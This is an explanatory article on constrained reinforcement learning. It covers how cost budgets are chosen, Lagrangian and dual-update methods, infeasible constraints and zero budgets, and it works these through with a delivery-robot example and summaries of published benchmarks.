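# Choosing cost budgets and handling infeasible constraints in constrained reinforcement learning

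## Rewards, costs and budgets: the problem and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training searches for a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, with a high total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, which counts something the designers want little of, such as collisions or energy, and the designers set a numerical limit on it. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the example of a government that wants to slow a virus while keeping the economy productive.

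The limit brings two practical difficulties. Somebody has to choose the number, and there may be no behaviour that stays under it.

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a distribution of starting states and a reward function. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. In the formulation that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use, a cost function C assigns a number to every step, for instance 1 for touching an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The expected cost of a policy π is then

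J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later costs count for less. J(π) is the same sum for rewards. The limit d is the budget. The policies that meet every budget form the set

Π_C = {π : J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every cost i},

and the task is to find the policy in Π_C with the highest J. Some authors write the same problem with lower bounds on extra rewards instead of upper bounds on costs; a change of sign turns one form into the other.

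### A delivery robot with three routes

A robot carries parcels across a building. On each trip it picks one of three routes, and the cost is the number of obstacles it touches. It must make every trip, so it cannot avoid cost by staying in its dock.

| Route | Reward per trip | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 |
| Slow | 6 | 1 |
| Slow, with an idle stop | 2 | 1 |

J and J_C are undiscounted averages per trip, and the robot may choose its route at random. Every route has a cost of at least 1, so no mixture of routes brings the average below 1. The minimum achievable cost, d_min, is therefore 1, and the robot cannot meet a budget of 0.5 however long it trains. The idle stop loses 4 units of reward without lowering cost, so the best policy under a budget never includes it, but a robot that only minimised cost would have no reason to avoid it.

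Now suppose the robot takes the fast route on a fraction p of its trips and the slow route on the rest. Its average cost is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p and its average reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p. More fast trips mean more reward, so under a budget d between 1 and 4 the best choice is the largest p that the budget allows, which is (d − 1)/3. Putting this into the reward gives the best-reward curve:

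V*(d) = 6 + 4(d − 1)/3, for 1 ≤ d ≤ 4.

The curve starts at 6, rises by 4/3 for each extra unit of budget and reaches 10 at a budget of 4, after which a larger budget does not increase the reward. At a budget of 2, the formula gives p = 1/3, so the agent takes the fast route on one trip in three and earns an average reward of 22/3, or about 7.33. The average cost per trip is 2, although no single trip costs exactly that.

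This randomness is typical of CMDPs. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that takes a fixed action in each state, but *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows with a two-state example that a CMDP may have no such policy. If the robot always had to take the same route, a budget of 2 would limit it to the slow route, with a reward of 6. The post also acknowledges that it can be hard to persuade people to accept randomisation, since it raises questions of accountability and explanation.

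### The Lagrangian and the dual update

Many learning algorithms handle the budget by turning it into a price. They work with the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

where the multiplier λ is the weight on cost relative to reward. For a fixed λ the term λd is a constant, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward reduced by λ times the cost. The robot's routes then score 10 − 4λ, 6 − λ and 2 − λ. Below λ = 4/3 the fast route wins, above it the slow route wins, and at exactly 4/3 the two tie.

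The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes the best attainable L. With a budget of 2, the best attainable L is 10 − 2λ up to λ = 4/3 and 6 + λ above that. Its minimum, at λ = 4/3, is 22/3, which equals V*(2). Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the two values are equal whenever rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limits. Their proof relies on the best-reward curve lying on or above the straight line between any two of its points. This holds because reward and cost are both linear in the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair, and a single policy can achieve any weighted average of two policies' shares.

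In practice an algorithm learns λ alongside the policy. After each round k it applies the dual update,

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + α(J_C(πₖ) − d)),

with a step size α. The multiplier rises when the policy is over budget and falls when there is room. The software library OmniSafe implements this rule; in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation page, the budget appears as a setting called "cost_limit".

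If the robot starts at λ = 0 with a budget of 2 and α = 0.1, and takes the best route for the current λ in each round, it goes fast for seven rounds while the rule raises λ by 0.2 a round to 1.4. It then goes slow, λ drops to 1.3, and λ begins to cycle through 1.3, 1.5 and 1.4, with one fast round followed by two slow ones. The average cost over a cycle is 2, which equals the budget. But the robot never follows the one-in-three policy in any single round, so an engineer who stopped training and kept the latest policy would have a robot that always goes fast or always goes slow. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) use this cycle in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They feed λ to the policy as part of the state and keep the dual update running after deployment, which provably samples actions from the optimal policy.

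These swings also do harm during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the dual update is a form of integral control, which responds late and overshoots because it reacts to the accumulated error. They damp the swings by adding terms for the current error and its rate of change. Damping does not help under a budget of 0.5, because the error never falls below 0.5 and λ grows without limit.

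### Why designers state a limit and not a weight

Setting λ by hand instead of choosing a budget can fail, even though each budget the robot can meet has a matching multiplier. Every weight below 4/3 produces a cost of 4 and every weight above it produces a cost of 1, so a designer who wants a cost of 2 won't get it from any of these weights. At exactly 4/3, all mixtures of fast and slow are equally good, so the weighted reward doesn't single out the mixture that meets the budget. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a similarly simple case in which no weighted sum of rewards induces the desired policy.

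The best-known experiment on this point comes from Achiam and colleagues (2017), who introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that recomputes its multipliers at every update. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) still ranks CPO as a landmark. In their Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running round a circle of radius 10 and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it strays more than 3 units to either side of the centre line. The budget was 10. For comparison, they trained the same robot with an unconstrained algorithm and a fixed penalty weight of 1, 5 or 50. The penalty applied to a padded version of the cost, which added the estimated chance of entering the forbidden zone within the next 20 steps. With a weight of 1, the robot collected its reward but ran up massive costs. With a weight of 5, it kept costs down but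 never learned to earn any reward. Achiam and colleagues tried nothing between 1 and 5, so a workable weight may well exist there. The test does show that a designer gets little warning, because a fivefold increase in the weight was enough to take the robot from massive costs to no reward.

Later comparisons support this. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), a controller with learned multipliers violated its limits less often and by smaller amounts than versions with fixed weights. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, ran a cleaner test outside reinforcement learning, on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step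 sizes for a dual update, 15 did. They acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a usable weight.

Their broader argument is that a weight has no meaning by itself, because it depends on the units of reward and cost. Paternain and colleagues had already remarked that there is no straightforward relation between a weight and the resulting level of cost. A budget is in the units of the cost, so anyone can check whether the trained agent meets it and see when somebody raises it. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

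When the cost stands for a mild preference with no natural threshold, a hard limit is stricter than the problem warrants, as Ramirez and colleagues accept. The dual update also needs tuning. OmniSafe warns that a large initial λ or step size can leave the agent with little reward, and that small ones can let it break the limit. In Ant-Circle, a version with the ordinary dual update stayed roughly within budget until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and its cost rose faster than λ could adjust. Ramirez and colleagues answer that a bad step size gives a poor solution to the right problem, whereas a bad weight means solving the wrong one. That is persuasive if someone can justify the budget, but an arbitrary budget is no better founded than a weight, although it is easier to check.

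### Three conditions that share the word "infeasible"

Papers use "infeasible" for several conditions that need different remedies. An infeasible problem is one in which Π_C is empty, so no policy meets every budget. The robot's problem is infeasible with a budget of 0.5, and more training cannot fix that. Someone has to change the budget, how cost is counted, or the available routes.

By contrast, a robot that has a budget of 2 and goes fast on every trip has an average cost of 4, twice its budget, but a policy within the budget exists and training may still find it. Achiam and colleagues call a policy that exceeds the limit in this way an "infeasible iterate", and CPO can respond with a recovery step, an update that only lowers cost. "Violating policy" is a clearer name, because the problem itself is feasible.

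A single state can also be infeasible. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat a state as infeasible when no policy that starts there can satisfy the constraint. In their running example of emergency braking, a controller that looks only five steps ahead lets the car get too close to the obstacle, then violates the constraint despite braking as hard as it can. The delivery robot would have the same problem if it were limited to 2 contacts on each individual trip. Halfway down the fast route, with nowhere to turn round, it could no longer stay within the limit, although it could easily have done so by taking the slow route.

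Yang and colleagues trace such failures to poorly trained policies and poorly designed constraints. In one of their runs, a policy with only 50 steps of training violates its planning constraint while the car is still within the real limit, and the car breaks that limit later. With 10,000 steps of training, the problem largely disappears.

Papers that draw these distinctions still use the terms differently. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines a state as "safe" if it satisfies the constraints now and "feasible" if it continues to satisfy them under the current policy. It defines a policy as feasible if it has at least one feasible state. Such a policy could still far exceed an average budget, because the average is taken over all starting states.

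### Strict feasibility

Many theorems about CMDPs assume strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition, which requires a policy that meets every budget with room to spare. For a single cost, this means that J_C(π̄) ≤ d − ξ for some policy π̄ and some margin ξ > 0. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) assumes this condition throughout. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) explains that the assumption is useful because it gives an explicit, finite upper bound on the optimal multiplier.

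The ceiling takes one line to derive. At the optimal multiplier λ* no policy has a Lagrangian above V*(d), and the Lagrangian of π̄ is at least J(π̄) + λ*ξ, so

λ* ≤ (V*(d) − J(π̄))/ξ.

For the robot with a budget of 2, the slow route leaves a margin of 1, so the upper bound on λ is (22/3 − 6)/1 = 4/3, which is the exact multiplier. With a budget of 1, the slow route still meets the limit, but no policy stays strictly below it. Every λ from 4/3 upwards is then optimal, so the optimal multipliers have no upper bound.

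*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses "strict feasibility" in a second sense, to mean that the policy the algorithm returns must meet the original limit. The algorithm ensures this by aiming for a slightly tighter limit.

*A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* also remarks that Slater's condition holds trivially for many practical problems. That is fair when the budget is generous, but the condition fails whenever a designer sets the budget at the lowest cost the agent can reach. It therefore always fails for a budget of zero on a cost that is never negative, because no policy can have a cost below zero.

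## Stating the limit: what is counted, over what period, and whether any amount is allowed

Training software takes the budget as a number, but how strict that number is depends on how costs are counted. If each step in contact with an obstacle has a cost of 1, a budget of 25 per episode is strict when episodes last 10,000 steps and has no effect when they last 20. The designer therefore has to specify what counts as a cost, over what period costs are added up, and whether the limit applies to an average or to every episode. If the event is serious enough, the designer may want to allow no occurrences.

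### Costs of 0 or 1

A cost function can return any number, such as the force of an impact, and few people could say what total force per episode is acceptable. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, mention an earlier team that first had to train an agent with no limit to find the range of its costs. Roy and colleagues propose a cost of 1 on each step where the agent shows a specified behaviour and 0 on every other step. The average cost per step is then the share of steps with that behaviour, so the budget is the maximum share allowed, between 0 and 1.

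Ubisoft, the video-game company where Roy did this research as an intern, gives the example of a game character that jumps too much. A designer would find it hard to choose the right penalty for a jump, but can easily limit jumping to at most 10% of steps. Ubisoft adds that the character can still jump when it absolutely needs to. This is true only to the extent that the reward reflects that need, because the agent will use its permitted jumps wherever they increase the reward most.

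Roy and colleagues showed that hand-tuned penalties are a poor way to make an agent meet required frequencies. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. With the first two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and did the task well. With all three, none of the 343 did. When they instead specified the frequencies and let a Lagrangian method find the weights, the agent could meet any one requirement and still solve the task. With five requirements at once, it stayed within the limits but didn't reach the goal until they also required it to succeed in 99% of episodes. Frequencies are easy to specify, but an agent may still struggle to learn to meet several at once.

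With 0-or-1 costs, a light brush and a hard crash count the same. A designer who cares about the difference can define two costs, one for any contact and one for contact above a given force, and set a much lower limit on the second.

A frequency also depends on what it is divided by. Suppose the delivery robot's slow route takes 100 steps and the idle stop adds another 100. The robot touches one obstacle per trip either way, but the idle stop lowers its contacts from 1% of steps to 0.5%. It could then meet a limit of 0.5% of steps by standing still, without hitting fewer obstacles. Counting contacts per trip removes the incentive to stand still, as does fixing the episode length. Roy and colleagues raise a related concern that an agent may try to end an episode early if it receives penalties, or prolong it if it receives bonuses.

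### From frequencies to totals

Most theory uses discounted totals, so a frequency needs converting. Roy and colleagues write the expected cost as

J_C(π) = Z · P, where Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … up to the end of the episode,

and P is the probability that the agent shows the behaviour on a step drawn with these same discounted weights. Dividing the budget by Z therefore gives a frequency. In a long episode Z is close to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, so a limit of 10% of steps is a discounted budget of 10. The table gives further conversions for an episode of 1,000 steps in which the behaviour occurs at a steady rate.

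| Share of steps | Undiscounted total | Discounted total, γ = 0.99 | Discounted total, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 63.2 |
| 2.5% | 25 | 2.5 | 15.8 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

The second row is the common case. Researchers often use a limit of 25 on Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. Over 1,000 steps, that limit allows violations on 2.5% of steps. If an engineer enters 25 where the software takes a total discounted at 0.99 per step, the limit allows violations on 25% of steps, ten times the rate.

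Short episodes cause a smaller error. Over 100 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, Z, the sum of the discount weights, is only 63.4, so a budget of 10 allows the behaviour on nearly 16% of steps.

Published formulas can also be misleading. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same symbol for the threshold in the discounted limit and in its per-step form, but the two thresholds differ by a factor of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99.

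The conversion also assumes a steady rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a contact on step 69 counts half as much as one at the start. An agent that makes 25 contacts in its first 25 steps has a discounted cost of about 22, while one that makes them in the last 25 of 1,000 steps has a cost of about 0.001. A discounted budget of 2.5 rules out the first agent but allows the second, which is rarely what a designer wants from a collision limit. In practice, Roy and colleagues avoid this by weighting every step in a batch equally and averaging the cost, so the designer can enter 10% as 0.1.

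Whether a limit has any effect also depends on when episodes end. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) changed a task from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, so that any collision ended the episode. An episode could then contain at most one collision, so a limit of 25 would have had no effect. They set the limit for the constrained algorithms to 0, the best value they found.

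### What an average leaves open

A policy that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode has the same average cost as one that incurs 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and zero in the rest. Both satisfy an average limit of 25, even though, if episodes last 1,000 steps, the second policy is in contact with an obstacle throughout its bad episode. Liu and colleagues point out that a positive limit on the average lets some episodes exceed it as long as others stay below it. Testing can easily miss the bad episodes, because a run of 50 episodes has a 28% chance of containing none.

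A limit on the average suits costs that add up across episodes, such as energy or wear, because a low-cost episode can offset a high-cost one. It is a poor fit when each episode can harm a different person. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) give the example of drug dosing, where the doctor wants to keep toxicity below a threshold. A mild reaction in one patient doesn't offset a toxic dose given to another.

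A designer can instead limit every episode, so that its total cost C never exceeds d. This suits a resource that runs out within the episode, such as a battery. When chance plays a part, no policy may be able to promise that much, and the designer can limit the probability of excess:

P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the tolerated share of episodes over the limit. This fits when crossing the line is what matters and the distance beyond it is not. The policy with one terrible episode in 40 passes such a limit at d = 25 and δ = 5%, because it goes over only 2.5% of the time, while a policy that costs 26 in every episode fails.

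If the size of the excess matters too, as with repair bills or injuries, a limit on the average cost of the worst episodes is more suitable. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean cost over, for instance, the worst 5% of episodes. Under the one-in-40 policy, half of those episodes cost 1,000 and the other half cost nothing, so the CVaR is 500, while the steady policy's is 25.

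For the delivery robot, the same number 2 allows quite different behaviour under each kind of limit.

| Limit on contacts | Largest share of fast trips | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 2 per trip | 1/3 | 7.33 | 2 |
| At most 2 on at least 90% of trips | 1/10 | 6.40 | 1.3 |
| Worst 10% of trips average at most 2 | 1/30 | 6.13 | 1.1 |
| At most 2 on every trip | 0 | 6 | 1 |

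Dragazis and Pacchiano show what a probability limit does to a single decision. In their model the dose scales both the expected toxicity and its variability. Let m be the expected toxicity at full dose, κ a bound on the scale of the noise, and g the fraction of the full response that a smaller dose produces. The dose meets the limit if

g · (m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where τ is the toxicity threshold. With m = 1, κ = 0.5 and τ = 1.2, a limit on expected toxicity permits the full dose. A limit that tolerates excess in 5% of cases permits only 54% of the full response. The rule is cautious, because it has to hold for any noise within the bound. In their experiments it led to substantially fewer violations than limits on expected cost. Their problem has no sequence of states, however, since each patient is a separate decision.

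In a sequential problem, a designer can turn a limit on the probability of exceeding d into an ordinary budget. The agent incurs a new cost of 1 at the end of any episode whose original cost totals more than d, and the budget for the new cost is δ. The agent then has to observe its running total of the original cost, because the right action depends on how much of d is left.

### The case for allowing none

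Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept positive budgets for battery use and wear, but argue that the budget should be zero in tasks where each violation is a catastrophe, such as a robot colliding with a person.

They also object to how people choose positive budgets. In their experience, the amount of violation needed for learning to progress is around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on a box-pushing task and well below 1 on speed-limit and circling tasks. It also depends on the algorithm, the neural network and the training settings. An engineer who raises the budget until training works is tuning a parameter of the algorithm, but the resulting number appears in the specification as the amount of harm that somebody accepted.

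A limit of zero also has the mathematical advantage that limits on the average, on every episode and on the worst cases all become the same requirement, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. The meaning of this requirement doesn't depend on the discount factor or the length of the episode.

Liu and colleagues define a "hard" constraint slightly more broadly, as a budget equal to the lowest cost of any possible episode. A budget of 1 is hard in this sense for the delivery robot. No trip costs less than 1, so the average can be 1 only if every trip costs exactly 1.

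The argument about tuning is convincing, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Wagner and colleagues draw. It shows that ease of training is a bad reason for choosing a particular budget. A positive budget can still be a genuine specification, as when a safety authority tolerates one minor contact per thousand hours for reasons unrelated to training.

### SB-TRPO: an update rule for a zero budget

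Wagner and colleagues designed Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) because existing algorithms perform poorly when the cost budget is zero. Like CPO, it keeps each update within a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the algorithm's estimates to be reliable. With a budget of zero, CPO searches that region for a policy with no cost. Early in training, the region usually contains no such policy, so CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward.

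SB-TRPO asks for only part of that cut. Let c* be the lowest cost within the trust region around the current policy πₖ. The next policy is the one with the highest reward that satisfies

J_C(π) ≤ J_C(πₖ) − β(J_C(πₖ) − c*),

where β, the safety bias, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the delivery robot always goes fast, at a cost of 4, and a single update can move at most a fifth of its trips to the slow route. The lowest cost within reach is 3.4. With β = 0.75, the value in the main experiments, the robot has to cut its cost by 0.45 instead of 0.6 and can use the remaining freedom for reward. Setting β = 1 gives back CPO's behaviour, except that SB-TRPO picks the policy with the most reward when several cut cost equally.

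A two-state example shows why the slack can help. An agent can enter a second state, where one action safely earns the reward and another sometimes incurs a cost. The best policy enters and always takes the safe action. While the agent still sometimes takes the risky action, the quickest way to cut cost includes entering less often. CPO's updates can never make the agent enter more often, so if it starts by entering half the time, it ends with at most half the attainable reward. SB-TRPO can instead use its slack to unlearn the risky action.

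For finite problems, Wagner and colleagues prove that the exact update converges to the lowest achievable cost and, when β is below 1, to the highest reward among policies with that cost. The delivery robot would end up on the slow route without the idle stop. The theorem also covers problems where the lowest cost is above zero, where the rule can be awkward. If the robot had another route with a cost of 0.99 and a reward of 0, SB-TRPO would converge to it, giving up 6 units of reward to avoid 0.01 contacts per trip.

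The practical version estimates the update from samples and blends two directions, one that raises reward and one that lowers cost. Wagner and colleagues compared it with ten existing algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, setting the limit to 0 and training each algorithm for 20 million steps with five random seeds. They report the share of episodes with no violation, which average cost alone does not show. SB-TRPO reached 98% to 100% on the circling task and the two speed-limit tasks. On the four tasks that involve pushing a box or reaching goals among hazards, it reached only 66% to 79%, with an average cost per episode of between 8 and 18.

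The trade-off is visible in the results on Point Goal, a task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals. TRPO-Lagrangian is a standard method that uses a dual update, and FOCOPS is a faster method related to CPO.

| Algorithm, limit 0 | Episodes without violation | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.11 | 17 |
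| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 | 88 |

CPO violates the constraint least but moves away from the goals, while FOCOPS collects reward but violates the constraint constantly. SB-TRPO makes useful progress on the task with moderate violations, which is an improvement but still far from zero. Its average cost of 18 is below the usual limit of 25, even though about a third of its episodes contain a violation and those episodes have an average cost of more than 50. This is good evidence for reporting the share of episodes without violations, whatever the budget is. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, and recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

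Wagner and colleagues also gave four of the older algorithms a limit of 15. On the swimming task, the share of clean episodes fell to 1% or less for all four. On the circling task, CPO fell from 99% to 54%. They conclude that on the easier tasks the looser limit made agents less safe without much gain in reward. Their figures for the circling task support this for two of the four algorithms, but not for CPO or its variant C-TRPO. Reward from clean episodes rose from 0.96 to 8.3 for CPO and from 0.54 to 11 for C-TRPO. On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a limit of 15 came close to SB-TRPO, with 66% clean episodes and a clean-episode reward of 1.2, compared with 68% and 1.6 for SB-TRPO.

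The budget works as a tuning parameter, as Wagner and colleagues say, and is sometimes useful as one. SB-TRPO has its own tuning parameter, β, which trades reward against safety almost linearly between 0.6 and 0.9. Unlike a budget, β won't be mistaken for the number of collisions that are acceptable. A team that needs a positive limit to get training started can get much the same benefit by recording the training limit separately from the specification and testing the finished agent against the specification.

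### Objections to a zero budget

In a random environment, a budget of zero may be impossible to meet. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a small grid with a lava square, in which a random action replaces the agent's own on a quarter of its steps. An agent that has to pass near the lava will sometimes fall in, even if it always tries to avoid it. They therefore define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state as small as possible, which need not be zero. A robot with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unavoidable slip on each step will slip at least once in about 10% of 1,000-step episodes. Neither that robot nor a far more dangerous one can meet a budget of zero, so somebody still has to decide what rate is tolerable.

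Many of the field's guarantees also no longer apply when the limit is zero, because no policy can be strictly feasible and the optimal multiplier loses its upper bound. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that, without strict feasibility, no algorithm that learns from another policy's data can guarantee a result within the limit.

The loss is most serious for safety during training. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) guarantee with high probability that the agent meets its budget in every training episode. They assume a starting policy whose expected cost is below the budget by some margin under every model of the environment that the designers consider plausible. No policy can meet this condition when the budget is zero, because their costs are never negative. Wagner and colleagues' convergence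 proof does not need strict feasibility, but they assume that training takes place in simulation, where violations do no harm. A designer who wants zero violations while the agent learns on real hardware can therefore rely on neither result.

The dual update has a problem of its own. With d = 0 it becomes

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + αJ_C(πₖ),

and since the cost is never negative, λ can only stay where it is or rise. Wagner and colleagues argue that this makes Lagrangian methods very sensitive to the starting value: a small one permits unsafe behaviour, and a large one can leave the agent permanently over-cautious.

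Whether λ's one-way movement does harm depends on whether the agent can reduce its cost to exactly zero. Suppose the delivery robot has a detour with no obstacles and a reward of 3. With exact costs, a step size of 0.1 and a start at zero, λ climbs to about 3 within 20 rounds, the robot switches to the detour, and λ stops rising. Now suppose that random exploration during training causes 0.02 stray contacts per trip on the detour. λ then rises by 0.002 every round, reaching nearly 5 after another 1,000 rounds, and reward counts for less and less in the updates. Under a budget of 0.1, the same stray contacts would be below the limit and λ would fall. This is a reasonable argument for a small positive limit during training, even when the specification is zero. Roy and colleagues address the growth directly by normalising the multipliers.

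### When a fixed penalty can enforce zero

A zero budget does not require an exact multiplier. The fast route earns 7 more than the detour at a cost of 4, so any penalty above 7/4 per contact makes it worse than the detour. The slow route earns 3 more than the detour at a cost of 1, so the penalty has to exceed 3. Any λ above 3 therefore makes the detour the best choice, and 300 works as well as 4. The same reasoning applies to any finite problem in which some policy has zero cost. For any given penalty, some policy that takes a fixed action in each state is optimal. There are only finitely many such policies, so a large enough λ makes every one that incurs a cost worse than the best zero-cost policy. A budget of 2 is different because no fixed weight could reliably produce it.

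*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for deterministic systems, including ones with continuous states. If the system starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever, any large enough finite penalty on failure makes every optimal controller both safe and optimal for the original constrained task.

The size of the penalty depends on how long after a bad action the failure comes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers a deterministic system in which an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, after which the agent receives −C on every step forever. At best, the unsafe action earns the maximum reward r_max for H steps before the penalties begin. At worst, the safe action earns the minimum r_min forever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that safe actions are always better if

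C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a C of about 0.11 is enough if failure follows within 10 steps. C has to be about 1.7 if failure can take up to 100 steps, and about 151 if it can take up to 500.

Randomness also raises the penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues divide it by K, which measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. In their four-state example, K is 1 when actions always work, 0.5 when they fail a quarter of the time, and 0 when they fail half the time. When K is 0, the agent's choices don't affect its chance of ending safely, so no penalty can help.

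Unless the set of policies is finite or conditions like those of Massiani and colleagues hold, there may be no finite penalty that enforces the limit. Suppose a robot chooses a speed s between 0 and 1, with reward s and cost s². It can meet a budget of zero by standing still. But under a penalty λ of at least 1/2, the best speed is 1/(2λ), which is above zero for every finite λ, because at low speeds the cost shrinks faster than the reward.

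Massiani and colleagues warn that even where a large penalty is harmless in theory, it can cause poor exploration and numerical problems in practice. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. Designers usually have to find it by trial and error because they can seldom calculate it in advance.

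## Who sets the budget, and on what grounds

A budget might be chosen by the researchers who publish a benchmark, the engineers who design a system, the company that operates it, a safety regulator, or the people the system might hurt. Each group knows different things, and a number that suits one purpose may be unjustified for another. The most widely copied budget in the field, 25, comes from a benchmark.

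### The customary limit of 25

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and set a budget of 25 in all their constrained runs, without giving a reason for that value. They describe the budget as a hyperparameter, and they deliberately left it out of the Safety Gym environments because they thought the system's human designer should choose it.

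Other researchers then adopted 25 as a convention. Nangue Tasse and colleagues cite Ray and colleagues as their reason for using it. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker still used it five years later in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024). The paper on the *OmniSafe* software library (2023) calls 25 the target cost "for a safe policy", which makes a setting from one set of experiments almost a definition of safety. Wagner and colleagues instead set the limit to 0 for every algorithm they compared.

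Using the same budget for every task makes results easier to compare, but that budget is stricter on some tasks than on others. In *OmniSafe*, an agent trained with TRPO and no cost limit has an average cost of about 46 on the easier version of Point Goal and about 202 on the harder one. A budget of 25 therefore requires a 46% reduction on the first task and an 88% reduction on the second.

Ray and colleagues had already found that the same budget reduced reward far more on crowded tasks. Their PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a dual update to the standard algorithm PPO, earned 35% of the unconstrained reward on the nine tasks with fewer hazards and 13% on the nine with more. With Doggo, a four-legged robot, it earned almost nothing. Doggo did learn to walk in unconstrained training, so they took the near-zero reward as a sign that the field needed better algorithms. We can't tell from their results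 how much of the loss came from the algorithm and how much from the budget.

A designer cannot judge how demanding a budget is from the cost of an unconstrained agent. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the unconstrained agent's cost on a running task was 37 times the limit, yet the constrained algorithms kept between 25% and 48% of its reward. On a button-pressing task with the Doggo robot, the unconstrained agent's cost was only 7.6 times the limit, but no constrained algorithm kept more than 6% of its reward.

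### A test of one budget for every task

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue that benchmark budgets should differ between tasks. The paper is mainly about learning constraints from human preferences, but they also test a uniform budget on six Safety Gymnasium tasks. Their main experiments used a cost budget of 5 for three running and walking tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They then repeated the experiments with a budget of 20 for every task. The table gives the rewards for PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs.

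| Task | Original budget | Reward at original budget | Reward at budget 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | +7% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | +1% |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | +6% |
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 | 23.5 | none |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 | −62% |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 | −71% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a uniform budget is uninformative because it is too loose to matter on simple tasks and makes complex ones infeasible. They say that returns on Push and Button fell to near zero for all four methods, so the methods could not be told apart.

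The figures support a milder version of this. PPO-Lagrangian lost most of its reward but not all of it, keeping 38% on Push and 29% on Button. Three of the four methods did earn similar rewards on Push, between 1.77 and 1.90, but their costs differed. Two were close to the budget of 20, and the third reached 28. The looser budget still bound on the simple tasks, since PPO-Lagrangian's costs rose to about 20 on all three, but the extra violations earned it very little reward.

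It would also be wrong to call Push and Button infeasible. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 19.8 on one and 18.5 on the other, so policies within the budget exist, though they earn little reward, at least with this algorithm.

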